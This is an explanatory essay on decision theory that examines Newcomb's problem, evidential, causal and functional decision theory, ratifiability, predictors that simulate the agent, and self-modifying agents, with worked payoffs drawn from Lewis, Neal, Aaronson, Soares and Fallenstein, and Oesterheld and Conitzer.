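# Reflective consistency of decision theories when the predictor simulates the agent

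## The problem, the theories and the test

A decision theory is a general rule for choosing between acts when their outcomes are uncertain. It is reflectively consistent if an agent that follows it would not choose to replace it with another rule. This is easy to achieve when nobody else responds to how the agent decides. It is harder when another party forecasts the agent's choice and pays according to the forecast, because the agent's way of deciding then affects what it stands to gain. One way to forecast the choice is to simulate a copy of the agent, give it the same choice and watch what it does. The copy reasons as the agent does, and neither may be able to tell whether it is the agent or the copy.

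### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the standard case, and the philosopher Robert Nozick presented it to other philosophers in 1969. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives a version in which an agent faces two boxes, a transparent one holding K = $1,000 and an opaque one holding either nothing or M = $1,000,000. The agent may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A reliable predictor has already forecast the choice. It put the million in the opaque box if it expected one-boxing and left the box empty if it expected two-boxing. The agent knows all this.

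| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes one box | M = $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | M + K = $1,001,000 | K = $1,000 |

In either column, taking both boxes yields $1,000 more than taking one. The predictor has already made its prediction, so the agent's choice cannot change which column applies. By the argument from dominance, if one act does better than another in every state of the world, and the agent cannot influence the state, the agent should choose that act. The argument for taking one box rests on the predictor's reliability. People who take one box nearly always get the million and people who take both nearly always get $1,000, so an agent who knows this should expect to do far better with one box. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey of philosophers, 39% favoured two boxes and 31% favoured one.

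### Two ways to calculate expected value

Both camps can say that they maximise expected value. They disagree about which probabilities to use. Write A for an act, S for a state (here, what the predictor expected) and u(A, S) for the value of doing A in S. Evidential decision theory (EDT) weights each outcome by the probability of the state conditional on the act:

V(A) = Σ P(S | A) · u(A, S)

Causal decision theory (CDT) uses the probability that S would hold if the agent were to do A, written P(A > S):

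U(A) = Σ P(A > S) · u(A, S)

Robert Stalnaker suggested the causal formula in a 1972 letter to David Lewis, and Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed it in print in 1978. Lewis later offered a version without "if" statements. It lists the hypotheses about how the agent's acts causally affect what it cares about, and weights each by the agent's credence, or degree of belief, in it. The versions agree about Newcomb's problem.

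The two kinds of probability differ whenever an act is evidence of something it does not cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the distinction between evidence and causation with a coin of unknown bias. Heads on the first toss is a reason to expect heads on the next, although the first toss has no effect on the second.

Suppose now that the predictor is right with probability R whichever way the agent chooses, and that the agent values money in proportion to its amount. The evidential calculation is:

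- one box: R · M
- both boxes: (1 − R) · M + K

With R = 0.99 that makes $990,000 for one box and $11,000 for both. One box is better whenever R · M exceeds (1 − R) · M + K, which simplifies to

R > 1/2 + K/(2M) = 0.5005.

So EDT recommends one box even if the predictor does little better than a coin toss. Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, derived the same threshold in a more general form, for a predictor that may be better at spotting one sort of agent than the other. EDT then recommends one box if the average of the predictor's accuracy about one-boxers and its accuracy about two-boxers exceeds 0.5005. For example, a predictor might be right about every one-boxer but only 1% of two-boxers. Its average accuracy is 0.505, so EDT still recommends one box, valuing it at $1,000,000 and both at $991,000.

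For the causal calculation, let q be the agent's credence that the million is already in the opaque box. The agent's act cannot change what is there, so the same q applies to both acts:

- one box: q · M
- both boxes: q · M + K

The difference is K for every value of q and does not depend on R. Relabelling the states as "the predictor was right" and "the predictor was wrong" does not make R relevant or change the causal recommendation. Dominance no longer applies to the relabelled table, since taking one box does better if the predictor was right and worse if it was wrong. But whether a fixed forecast turns out right depends on what the agent does, so the causal probability of "right" is q for taking one box and 1 − q for taking both. Taking both boxes is then worth (1 − q) · K + q · (M + K), which is again q · M + K.

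Some evidential theorists deny that EDT recommends taking one box. Ellery Eells argued that the agent's beliefs and desires are the common cause of the choice and the forecast, so an agent that knows them by introspection already has all the evidence about the forecast that its choice could provide. EDT then makes the same recommendation as CDT. Paul Horwich replied that an agent may know its beliefs and desires without knowing how they will produce a choice. His reply seems especially strong when the predictor runs a copy of the agent. While deliberating, the agent does not know what it will choose, so it does not know what the copy chose, and its choice is still evidence about the forecast. It is reasonable to treat EDT as a one-boxing theory in such cases.

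Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares (2017) proposed a third theory, functional decision theory (FDT), in *Functional Decision Theory*. An FDT agent treats its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and asks, "Which output of this very function would yield the best outcome?" It takes one box. The quoted wording is from *New paper*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares both worked.

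### The replica as predictor

Nozick did not specify how the predictor makes its forecast. Lewis proposed an answer while arguing that Newcomb's problem and the prisoner's dilemma are the same problem. He first removed the parts of the story he thought inessential. The forecast need not come before the choice, provided that the choice has no causal effect on it. Nobody even needs to believe a forecast, since a computer could send a pulse of current to a machine that pays out the money. Lewis kept only a process that could warrant a prediction, that the agent cannot influence, and whose outcome determines whether the agent gets the million.

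Lewis's prime example of such a process is simulation, in which a replica of the agent faces a replica of the agent's predicament and either takes the thousand or leaves it. The agent then gets the million if and only if the replica leaves the thousand.

For Lewis, a replica could be an atom-for-atom duplicate, a scale model, a pattern of bits in a computer, beads on an abacus or marks on paper, as long as it corresponds to the agent in the right respects. The likeness can also be poor, because the threshold is only 0.5005. The easiest replica to find is another person in the same position. If two such people are in separate rooms, and each gets the million only if the other leaves the thousand, they face a prisoner's dilemma. If both leave the thousand, each gets $1,000,000. If both take it, each gets $1,000. If only one takes it, that person gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing.

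Lewis still rejected one-boxing. He would take the thousand however reliable the replica was because, he argued, his choice would not affect whether he got the million. This is a sound application of CDT to the person outside the simulation. But the replica also has to decide. If it is a good likeness, it weighs the same considerations and may well believe that it is the one who will be paid. Lewis considers the replica only as a source of evidence about the person outside. His main premise is false for the replica, whose choice causally affects whether anyone gets the million because the predictor acts on it.

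The *original* is the agent whose choice the predictor forecasts and who receives the payoff. The *simulated copy* is the process the predictor runs to find out what the original will choose. The *scan* is the moment when the predictor records the state it runs the copy from. An *instance* is either the original or a copy, when none of them can tell which it is.

### Policies, and three things that can be stable

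An agent can evaluate policies as well as single acts. A *policy* assigns a probability to each act for each thing the agent might observe. In the standard Newcomb problem the agent sees nothing informative before it chooses, so its policy is a single number, the probability p of taking one box. The *ex ante optimal* policy has the highest expected value calculated before the problem begins, counting everything that depends on the policy, including the predictor's forecast.

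Consider a predictor that runs one perfect copy and fills the opaque box if and only if the copy takes one box. Let the copy and the original randomise independently. The million is then in the box with probability p, and the original collects the extra thousand with probability 1 − p, so the policy is worth

p · M + (1 − p) · K.

The expected payoff rises steadily with p. The best policy is p = 1, which is worth $1,000,000, compared with $1,000 for an agent certain to take both boxes. A causal theorist can accept this calculation as readily as an evidential theorist, because before the scan the agent's policy is a cause of the forecast. The dispute is about whether the agent has any reason to act on that policy after the forecast is made.

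As Yudkowsky used the term in 2010, a decision theory is reflectively consistent if an agent that follows it sees no advantage in following some other theory instead. A market trader who accepts any late offer that beats carrying her goods home follows a rule that fails this test. Passing tourists ask around, learn how she decides, and offer very little. At each sale she is right that a low price is better than none. But by the same reasoning, she would prefer to be a trader who refuses low offers, because the tourists would then have learned that and offered more.

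An agent is dynamically consistent if what it chooses in advance to do later agrees with what it chooses when the time comes. Someone who resolves in the evening to go running at six, then switches off the alarm at six, is dynamically inconsistent, but his decision theory need not be at fault. In the evening he may wish he were less attached to his bed and still accept the principle of doing what best serves one's desires. The trader is dynamically consistent, because she gives the same answer in the morning and at closing time when asked whether to accept a low offer that a tourist has already made. Dynamic and reflective inconsistency often occur together, though, as in Newcomb's problem, where a causal agent would choose in advance to take one box but later takes both.

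Ratifiability is a condition on what the agent chooses. According to Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, Richard Jeffrey introduced it to deal with Newcomb's problem inside his own evidential system, after such cases had convinced him that the most auspicious act is not always the one to choose. Jeffrey's advice was to choose for "the person you expect to be when you will have chosen". Halpern (2018), in *A Note on the Existence of Ratifiable Acts*, uses a formal definition due to William Harper. An act A is ratifiable if, for every alternative B,

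Σ P(S | A) · u(A, S) ≥ Σ P(S | A) · u(B, S).

The probabilities on both sides are conditional on A. The agent supposes that it will do A, updates its beliefs about the world accordingly, and checks whether it would then prefer to do something else. Likewise, a policy is ratifiable if it is still best by the agent's own theory when the agent expects to follow it.

A child playing hide-and-seek with a brother who knows her well may find that no hiding place is ratifiable. Once she settles on one, she expects him to look there and would prefer another. In Halpern's version, a very accurate predictor puts $1,000 in whichever of two boxes, red or blue, it expects the agent not to choose. Neither choice is ratifiable, but tossing a fair coin is. Halpern proves that some ratifiable act, possibly a randomised one, always exists if randomising carries no penalty and provides no evidence beyond that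 provided by the acts in the mixture. The second condition fails if the predictor instead puts the money in the red box whenever it expects the agent to randomise. An agent that expects to toss the coin then prefers to take red, and an agent that expects to take red prefers blue.

In Newcomb's problem, an agent that expects to take one box gives the million a probability of R. It compares R · M for one box with R · M + K for both, so it would rather take both. An agent that expects to take both boxes compares (1 − R) · M + K for both with (1 − R) · M for one, so it still prefers both. Two-boxing is therefore the only ratifiable act, and it is also what CDT recommends. So a causal agent can be satisfied with its act, given that it is going to perform it, and still wish that it followed a different theory.

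### The test at three moments

We can test whether a theory is stable in this setting by applying it at three moments. Before the predictor scans the agent, we ask which policy the theory recommends adopting. When the agent stands before the boxes, we ask which act the theory recommends. We ask this again after the agent has seen what the predictor did, for instance by looking into the opaque box. At the two later moments, we ask what the theory recommends to the copy as well as to the original. Any disagreement among the answers is a sign of instability.

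If the simulated copy of the agent starts from the same state as the original and has the same information, the two will do the same thing, apart from any randomness. A conflict between them therefore shows up only when we ask what the theory would recommend to each if each knew whether it was the original or the copy.

A theory can pass this test and still be bad. The rule "always take as few boxes as possible" gives the same answer at every moment and to every instance, but following it would lead to bad decisions in most choices about boxes.

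Plain CDT, meaning CDT followed by an agent that is certain it is the original, fails the test. Suppose again that R = 0.99 and that the agent considers the problem before the scan. Making itself a one-boxer now would cause the predictor to expect one box, so its expected payoff would be $990,000, compared with $11,000 if it stayed as it is. By its own causal reasoning, it should be willing to pay up to $979,000 for the change.

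If the original agent cannot make such a change, it takes both boxes, because it can no longer influence the forecast and both boxes are worth $1,000 more than one whatever the opaque box holds. It would also take both if it looked inside first, getting $1,001,000 if it saw the million and $1,000 if it saw an empty box. Its answers after the scan are therefore consistent with each other but not with the answer it gave before the scan.

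The copy starts from the recorded state, so it too is certain that it is the original. It reasons that the forecast is already fixed and takes both boxes, which causes the predictor to leave the opaque box empty. If the copy had known it was a copy and had cared about the original's winnings, CDT would have recommended taking only the opaque box, because giving up a simulated thousand would have put a real million in front of the original. CDT's recommendation therefore also differs between the two instances.

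Causal theorists can accept all of this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they hold that it is rational to cultivate a disposition to take one box in preparation for the problem, but irrational to actually take one box. An agent that takes both boxes may have prepared badly, but it acts well given the situation it is now in. On this view, Newcomb's problem rewards irrationality. The position is coherent, and it means that failing the test does not by itself show that two-boxing is a mistake. But it also implies that a causal agent who expects such a predictor has reason, by causal standards, to stop being a causal agent before the scan.

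## Describing how the prediction is made

A causal agent would pay $979,000 to become a one-boxer only if changing its decision rule before the scan also changes the forecast. It does when the predictor runs a copy of the agent, but not when the predictor tests for a gene. Suppose a gene variant inclines people towards one box or two, and a predictor that tests for it is right 99% of the time. An agent that makes itself a one-boxer on the way to the test still has the gene it was born with, so by causal standards the change gains it nothing and costs it the extra $1,000. The two predictors are equally accurate and offer the same boxes, yet plain CDT recommends changing one's decision rule only for the predictor that runs a copy.

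An agent choosing in the gene test can be sure that it is the original, because a gene does not deliberate, but an agent facing a predictor that simulates it may be unsure whether it is the original or the simulation. Nobody can judge a decision theory until someone has described how the predictor works, and the usual story omits this description. Wolpert and Benford recall in *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?* (2010) that Newcomb himself would have taken one box because he saw no point in fighting "a God-like being".

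If the predictor runs copies, a full description answers these questions:

- What does the predictor scan, and when?
- What does the copy observe?
- How many copies does the predictor run?
- How often is the forecast wrong, and why?
- Does the copy go through the agent's reasoning about itself, or only its final choice?

The time of the scan matters because only thinking done before it can affect the forecast. The statistician Radford Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, has the predictor examine each participant in one room and fill the boxes before the participant enters a second room, with ample time to think. If the participant had to do all the thinking before the boxes were full, that thinking might causally influence the forecast, and CDT and EDT might not disagree. When a reader of the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's 2005 blog post *Dude, it’s like you read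 my mind* distinguished the moment just before the predictor gets its last data from the moment of choice, Aaronson answered that the problem is strange because it treats the two as identical. This makes sense for a predictor that runs a copy, since the last data it collects is the copy's choice.

The predictor also has to simulate the room around the copy, because a choice might depend on whether a pencil breaks during a calculation, in Neal's example. If anything in the simulated room looks wrong, the copy can work out that it is a simulation. Two-boxers sometimes imagine a friend in the room who can see into the back of the opaque box and would advise taking both boxes whatever was in it. Neal's earlier paper, *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, points out that if you are the copy, the friend may not be there.

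The simulation must also stop at some point. In comments on Aaronson's *Quantum Computing Since Democritus Lecture 18*, one reader asked what the simulated agent would find when it opened the box, and another asked why the predictor would not end the simulation once it knew the choice. Ending it then is the simplest arrangement. But if the agent can look into the box before choosing, the predictor has to show the simulated agent something, and the description of the problem has to specify what.

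The probability the agent should assign to being one of the copies depends on how many there are, but they can be hard to count. Neal asks whether a computer that performs every operation twice, to correct hardware errors, would be running one conscious being or two.

Errors can have several causes, so the accuracy R is a poor guide to how closely a copy resembles the original. Neal mentions a predictor that runs a faithful simulation but has a careless assistant who sometimes fills the boxes wrongly. The agent may also cause errors. If the original and an exact copy each choose by tossing a fair coin, they will disagree half the time, and R will be 0.5.

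A copy might go through everything the agent thinks after the scan, including its doubts about whether it is the copy and whether its decision theory is a good one. Or the predictor might reproduce only the last step, from the description of the problem to a choice. Aaronson and his critics disagree mainly about which of these a predictor needs.

### Prediction from categories

Neal argues that a predictor wouldn't need to simulate anyone to be accurate enough for EDT and CDT to disagree. It could sort people into categories and find out how often the members of each take one box. One of his categories is people born in North America who have never taken a philosophy course, are less than 180 cm tall and have a brain volume above 1,300 cm³. Height has no obvious bearing on decision theory, but it could still help with prediction, for instance because it is correlated with sex.

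The predictor would have to deceive people to collect its data, because people may not do in a real case what they say they would do in a hypothetical one. It would persuade a sample of people that they faced a real Newcomb problem with a predictor of a certain accuracy, and watch what they did. It would then repeat this with other claimed accuracies until it found one that the data allowed it to achieve.

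In Neal's worked example, 80% of people belong to a first category, in which 5% take one box. The other 20% belong to a second category, in which 55% do. Overall, 15% of people take one box. If the predictor forecasts the more common choice in each category, it correctly predicts 73.3% of one-boxers and 89.4% of two-boxers. Neal wants the same accuracy for both, so his predictor forecasts one box for everyone in the second category and for a randomly selected 13.9% of the first. It then correctly predicts 77.0% of both one-boxers and two-boxers, the highest equal accuracy that these categories allow.

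Suppose a participant knows all of these figures but not which category she is in. Her choice is evidence about her category. By Bayes' rule, someone who takes one box has a 73.3% probability of being in the second category, and someone who takes both has a 10.6% probability. The million is therefore in the box with probability 77.0% if she takes one box and 23.0% if she takes both. Under EDT, taking one box is worth $770,000 and taking both is worth $231,000.

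But within each category, two-boxers do better. In the first, they average $140,000 and one-boxers average $139,000. In the second, two-boxers get $1,001,000 and one-boxers get $1,000,000. One-boxers do better overall only because far more of them belong to the category for which the predictor always fills the box.

### What the participant may know

These figures also show why Neal adds a condition to the definition of Newcomb's problem. Nothing the participant knows while deliberating should rationally change the probability that the forecast is right, given the choice she makes. Let C stand for a correct forecast, A for her choice and B for everything she knows. The condition is that

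P(C | A, B) = R

for either choice. B covers her home town, her headache, her dislike of the decision theory course she once took, and how her deliberation has gone so far. EDT needs the condition because an agent has to use its own probabilities, which may differ from those that hold for the average participant.

If the participant knows that she is in the first category and knows how the predictor treats it, the condition fails. The million then has a 13.9% probability of being in the box whatever she does, and EDT, like CDT, recommends taking both boxes. Neal finds the same fault in a story by Viger, Hefer and Viger, in which an oracle asks a contestant only whether she is a graduate student in philosophy. The contestant knows that such students nearly always take both boxes, so she can infer that the opaque box is empty before she chooses.

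The condition can also fail if participants randomise. Suppose half of them take one box with probability 0.8 and the other half with probability 0.2. A predictor that can tell the two groups apart and forecasts each group's more likely choice is right 80% of the time. But a participant who has settled on 0.8 can deduce that the million is there, so she can be certain that the forecast is right if she ends up taking one box and wrong if she ends up taking two.

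If the participant does not know her category, the condition holds exactly. Partial knowledge has milder effects. Neal considers a predictor with R = 0.7 that uses two categories, containing 80% and 20% of the population. The participant knows her own category and both sizes but not how often people in either category take one box, and she has a uniform prior over the possible rates. The forecast is then right with probability 0.717 if she is in the larger category and 0.631 if she is in the smaller one. Both probabilities are well above the 0.5005 threshold, so EDT still recommends taking one box.

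Her private thoughts are a greater problem, because a participant who thinks of an unusual argument for taking both boxes might doubt that a predictor who knows only her category has foreseen it. Neal replies that the predictor can keep its categories secret or make them so narrow that her oddities are common within them. He proves that the condition holds under certain symmetry assumptions, which imply that nothing she knows distinguishes one category from another. He accepts that whether real people would meet the condition is an empirical question, but for his purposes it is enough that we can easily imagine a case in which they do.

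Some evidence suggests that moderate accuracy is achievable. Neal discusses an experiment by Shafir and Tversky (1992), who told 40 people that a computer program had predicted their choice from their earlier answers about prisoner's dilemmas. No such program existed, and 65% of the participants took one box. Shafir and Tversky later found that a simple rule applied to the earlier answers would have been right about 70% of one-boxers and 71% of two-boxers. These figures probably overestimate the rule's accuracy, as Neal notes, because Shafir and Tversky chose it using the same 40 people.

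Neal concludes that people should take both boxes when the predictor uses categories. The choice and the forecast are then correlated through common causes, such as upbringing or reading, which the choice does not affect. John Pollock had similarly argued that if you would take both boxes on learning which variant of a gene you had, whichever variant it was, you should take both without knowing. Arif Ahmed, who defends EDT, replies that these are different problems, because the choice is evidence about the box only until the agent learns which variant it has. EDT and CDT therefore still disagree about this kind of predictor. But none of these arguments depends on the status of a simulated copy, because the participant knows that she is not a simulation.

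### Why high accuracy might require a copy

Neal does not think that a predictor could reach an accuracy such as 99.99% through statistics alone. The more detail it uses about a person's brain, the fewer similar people it has data on, until there is no group left to generalise from. Some people's choices may also depend on whether they happen to recall a particular memory while thinking. He argues that the predictor would have to simulate these people's thoughts to forecast their choices.

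Aaronson had reached a similar conclusion by a different argument. He defined "you" as anything that suffices to predict your future behaviour. You could base your choice on anything, such as whether a childhood acquaintance's name has an odd number of letters, so a predictor that reliably forecasts the choice must be able to forecast anything else about you that the choice might depend on. He called this task "you-complete", by analogy with computer science, where a problem is complete for a class if solving it is enough to solve every other problem in the class. He concluded that the predictor must be running a simulation so detailed that it is another copy of you. He repeated the argument in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013). Both he and Neal infer that an agent facing such a predictor cannot tell whether it is the copy, and that it should take one box.

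Whether anyone could make such a copy of a person is unknown. Quantum mechanics does not allow copying an unknown quantum state without disturbing it. In *PHYS771 Lecture 18*, on free will, Aaronson asks whether everything needed to predict a person is stored in things like the strengths of connections between neurons, which can presumably be copied, or whether some of it is in microscopic states that cannot. Neal guesses that a close simulation is possible in principle, but that for some people it would have a significant chance of choosing differently from the original. He notes that the difficulty disappears for an artificial intelligence running on an ordinary digital computer, because a predictor could duplicate the program's state and run the duplicate on a faster machine in the same artificial surroundings. An exact copy is therefore a realistic assumption for a program but an idealisation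 for a human being.

### A coarse model may be enough

Aaronson's argument concerns what a predictor would need if the choice could depend on anything. Most people's choices probably depend on much less. A commenter on his post objected that the predictor only has to predict which box you pick, and that a small part of your brain might be enough for that. Aaronson replied that you could choose to involve any memory or feeling you cared about. Another commenter doubted this, arguing that people have limited computing power and cannot make a decision sensitive to every aspect of their experience.

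Aaronson then said that the predictor has to be just powerful enough to forecast the choice and anything the choice might be sensitive to. He still held that it must create another instance of you, at least at the moment of choice, but the qualification weakens that claim considerably. Someone who settled years ago on a rule for problems like Newcomb's will apply it whatever else is on their mind. A predictor that knows the rule and the payoffs can work out the choice without knowing what that person would name a dog. It has to reproduce only a short calculation that many other people also perform, and this doesn't create another instance of the person, just as two accountants who add up the same column of figures aren't copies of each other.

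Aaronson's lecture describes a prediction made from very little information. He wrote a simple program to guess which of two keys a student would press next, and it was usually right 70% to 80% of the time. It was right only 50% of the time against one student, who explained that he "just used his free will". Aaronson could not beat the program himself, although he knew how it worked.

Neal's and Aaronson's claim therefore seems right for a predictor that must be nearly perfect about everyone, including people who decide by counting letters. It does not hold when the agent has a simple, settled rule, because a coarse model could also predict that agent almost perfectly. Such a model does not reproduce thoughts about whether it is the original, so an agent that has those thoughts can conclude that it is not the model. It then has no reason to think that its choice will cause the predictor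 to fill the box. But unlike a gene, the model follows the agent's decision rule, so an agent that changes its rule before the scan also changes the forecast.

### Three predictors compared

| | Genes | Category statistics | One exact copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does the predictor scan, and when? | A gene variant, present from birth | Traits and personal history, before the choice | The agent's complete state, just before it deliberates |
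| What does the copy observe? | There is no copy | There is no copy | Everything the original observes before choosing |
| How many copies does it run? | None | None | One |
| How often is the forecast wrong, and why? | As often as people choose against their gene's tendency | 23% of the time in Neal's example, because members of a category differ | Never, unless the agent randomises or someone fills the box wrongly |
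| Does the copy go through the agent's reasoning about itself? | No | No | Yes, all of it that follows the scan |

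## Before the prediction: would the agent rewrite its own decision rule?

An agent that changes its decision rule before the scan also changes the forecast, but a change made afterwards is too late to affect it. Suppose a CDT agent gets one chance, at time 0, to choose the rule it will follow from then on. The agent is certain that it is the original, and it cares only about the money.

### The rule a causal agent would choose

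The agent expects to face Newcomb's problem later. It doesn't yet know whether the scan falls before or after time 0, but it will know by the time it reaches the boxes. If the scan came before, the choice of rule cannot affect the forecast. Let q be the agent's credence that the million will be in the box in that case. With R = 0.99, the causal values are:

| | Scan after time 0 | Scan before time 0 |
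|---|---|---|
| Rule takes one box | $990,000 | q · M |
| Rule takes both boxes | $11,000 | q · M + $1,000 |

The best rule takes one box if the scan came after time 0 and both boxes if it came before. If s is the agent's credence, at time 0, that the scan is still to come, this rule is worth (1 − s) · $1,000 more than always taking one box and s · $979,000 more than always taking both. If the agent would never learn when the scan happened, it would need a single answer for both cases. It would take one box whenever s · (2R − 1) · M exceeded K, which requires s to be only slightly above 0.1%.

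Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers*, part of an online reference work sympathetic to theories like FDT, calls the new rule Son-of-CDT. In its example, the agent rewrites itself at 7 a.m. and the predictor makes its forecast at 9 a.m., using a scan from either 6 a.m. or 8 a.m. The predictor can foresee the rewrite from the 6 a.m. scan, so it knows equally well with either scan which rule the agent will be following at 9 a.m. But the agent takes both boxes if the scan was at 6 a.m. and one box if it was at 8 a.m.

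Timing matters only because it determines what the rewrite can cause. A predictor that scans the agent at six and then calculates for three hours still counts as early, because a rewrite at seven can't affect the scan. The same applies in a prisoner's dilemma against a clone. Son-of-CDT cooperates with a clone made after seven but defects against one made before seven, even if the older clone rewrote itself in exactly the same way at the same moment.

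### Why the new rule is no longer causal decision theory

When the agent faces boxes that the predictor filled using the eight o'clock scan, CDT recommends taking both, while Son-of-CDT recommends taking one because it evaluates acts by the causal relations that held at seven. Soares and Fallenstein (2015) generalize this in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*: at any time t, CDT recommends adopting a rule that will always pick whatever would have been best by the causal relations at t. CDT's advice changes because the agent's choices can affect fewer things as time passes, even though its preferences stay the same. A causal agent that foresees this change has a reason to prevent it.

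Once adopted, the new rule is stable, because the agent keeps judging everything from the standpoint of seven o'clock, including any later proposal to rewrite itself. Arbital's *Son of CDT* adds that any agents the agent builds will also treat seven o'clock as special.

The rule is stable, but it doesn't deal well with predictors that got their information earlier. Soares and Fallenstein show this with a blackmail case. A researcher has a computer virus that would cost both him and a wealthy AI system $150 million. He can release it and then demand $100 million from the system to deactivate it. He is honest, can predict the system perfectly from its source code, and will release the virus only if he is confident of being paid. A CDT agent that finds the virus already released will pay, since $100 million is less than $150 million. If the agent had been able to rewrite itself before the researcher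 obtained its code, it would have made itself refuse, and he would not have released the virus.

In the version Soares and Fallenstein call retro blackmail, the researcher already has the agent's original code when the agent gets a chance to rewrite itself, but he hasn't yet decided whether to release the virus. He can work out from the code whether the agent will rewrite itself, so an agent that would make itself refuse to pay is safe. A CDT agent leaves itself unchanged. It reasons that the researcher's conclusions about the old code do not depend on what it does now, and that if he is going to release the virus anyway, it had better remain able to pay. The researcher therefore releases the virus. They note that such an agent might even pay $49 million to prevent the change, because it expects to lose $150 million with the change and $100 million without it.

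Son-of-CDT inherits this weakness because no agent can rewrite itself before it exists, so anyone who holds the program as its designers wrote it has information that predates any possible time 0. But if the designers expect the program to meet a predictor that will run it, then by causal standards they have reason to make it a one-boxer from the start. The argument also assumes the agent is certain that it is the original, because an agent that might be the researcher's test run could affect what he does by refusing.

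### The same choice for an evidential agent

An EDT agent judges a rule by what choosing it would be evidence of. If the scan is still to come, the values are again $990,000 for a one-boxing rule and $11,000 for a two-boxing rule. If the scan has already happened, a predictor that is still 99% accurate has probably also foreseen the choice of rule, so choosing a one-boxing rule is still good evidence that the million is there. The agent would therefore choose a one-boxing rule in either case, and since it would have taken one box anyway, it has no reason to change. In retro blackmail it accepts the rewrite, because accepting is evidence that the researcher predicted a refusal.

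EDT fails in other problems, where an act is evidence of something when the agent chooses, but an earlier commitment to the same act is not. Yudkowsky (2010), in *Timeless Decision Theory*, describes one set in a drug trial, called Newcomb's Soda. Each participant drinks one of two sodas, assigned pseudo-randomly with equal odds, and then chooses between chocolate and vanilla ice cream. One soda creates an unconscious desire for chocolate and the other for vanilla. Everyone who drank the soda that creates the desire for chocolate receives $1,000,000 after the trial, and everyone who eats vanilla receives $1,000. In earlier trials, 90% of those who chose each flavour had drunk the matching soda.

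When choosing its ice cream after drinking the soda, an EDT agent values chocolate at $900,000 and vanilla at $101,000. Before drinking, a commitment to either flavor is no evidence about which soda it will get, so it values committing to vanilla at $501,000 and committing to chocolate at $500,000. It would therefore pay up to $1,000 to bind itself to vanilla. A CDT agent chooses vanilla both before and after drinking.

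The 90% figure may not apply to an agent that strictly follows EDT. If the agent's calculation leads it to choose chocolate whichever soda it drank, its choice is no evidence about the soda, and it should switch to vanilla. The example works only if an undetected craving can affect the outcome of the agent's reasoning.

Soares and Fallenstein describe a case without this difficulty. An investing agent thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. A researcher finds out whether there is a scandal and predicts perfectly whether the agent would pay $100 million on receiving a certain message. He sends the message if there is no scandal and the agent would pay, or if there is a scandal and the agent would refuse. The message explains all this. On receiving it, an EDT agent pays, because paying means that there is no scandal. But paying does not prevent scandals.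 Before the message arrives, a rule of paying has an expected cost of 0.996 · $100 million + 0.004 · $150 million, or $100.2 million, and a rule of refusing has an expected cost of $0.6 million. An EDT agent would therefore pay up to $99.6 million to replace its own rule, if it could do so before the message arrived.

### Selling boxes to a causal agent

A two-boxer who leaves with $1,000 has missed out on a million but lost nothing she already had. In *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) describe an offer that makes a CDT agent lose money it could have kept by declining. A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and the buyer may buy one or neither. Yesterday she put $3 into each box she predicted he would not buy. Both believe her prediction is right with probability 0.75. The buyer has no way to randomize his choice that she cannot predict.

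Whichever box he buys has a 0.25 probability of holding $3. On average, the box is worth $0.75 and he loses $0.25. An EDT agent buys nothing.

A CDT agent uses the credences it has before it decides. Let p₀, p₁ and p₂ be its credences that the seller predicted no purchase, a purchase of the first box and a purchase of the second. The first box contains money with probability p₀ + p₂, and the second with probability p₀ + p₁. These add up to 1 + p₀, so at least one of them is 1/2 or more. That box seems worth at least $1.50, so the agent buys it for $1. Once it has paid, it takes its purchase into account and agrees with the seller that the box is probably empty.

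In the extended version, the buyer is certain to lose money. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she offers to cancel the sale for $0.20. The buyer cannot commit on Monday to any choice on Tuesday. He knows that he will buy a box on Tuesday and, viewing that purchase on Monday as an outsider would, expects it to lose him $0.25 on average. So he pays the $0.20. He could have kept all his money by turning down both offers.

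Oesterheld and Conitzer think this is worse than what happens in Newcomb's problem. There, a causal agent's advice to itself changes when the predictor scans it, and it can cite the scan as the moment it lost control over the opaque box. They add that evidential theorists cannot complain about such changes, because an EDT agent facing two transparent boxes will pay to commit itself to one box before it looks, but would otherwise take both after looking. But nothing comparable happens between Monday and Tuesday, since the predictor made its prediction on Sunday. The buyer's valuation changes only because Tuesday's choice has become his present choice.

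A CDT agent that rewrites its own decision rule, becoming Son-of-CDT, is protected from this seller only if it does so before the prediction on Sunday. If it fixes its Tuesday behaviour on Monday, it can no longer affect the prediction, so its causal calculation is the same as it would be on Tuesday and it commits to buying a box. It saves the $0.20 but loses $0.25 on average. On Saturday, it would see that becoming a buyer loses $0.25 on average while becoming a refuser loses nothing, and it would become a refuser.

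The seller does not need to predict very accurately, which answers causal theorists who might reply that nobody could predict them well enough. If she were right 55% of the time, she could put $2.10 in the boxes instead of $3. The buyer would still think that one of them was worth at least $1.05, and she would make an average of 5.5 cents per sale. A buyer who chose by tossing a coin she couldn't predict would gain $0.50 on average from the original offer, but she could respond by emptying both boxes whenever she saw him toss it. If the buyer were a deterministic program and she had its code, she could predict its choice by running it.

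Wolfgang Schwarz, in *More troublesome sequential choices*, defends CDT by denying that it recommends buying. His preferred version lets an agent choose only a ratifiable option. Neither box is ratifiable, for the same reason as in Halpern's case of the red and blue boxes, and refusing to buy isn't ratifiable either. A buyer about to refuse should think that the seller probably expected this and filled both boxes, which would make $1 a bargain. Schwarz concludes that the agent should remain undecided, and if the seller cannot foresee how the indecision will end, the agent makes a profit. If she can, there is no stable answer. Schwarz finds it intuitive that buying nothing is then still better than buying, but he also understands the view that no option is either permissible or forbidden.

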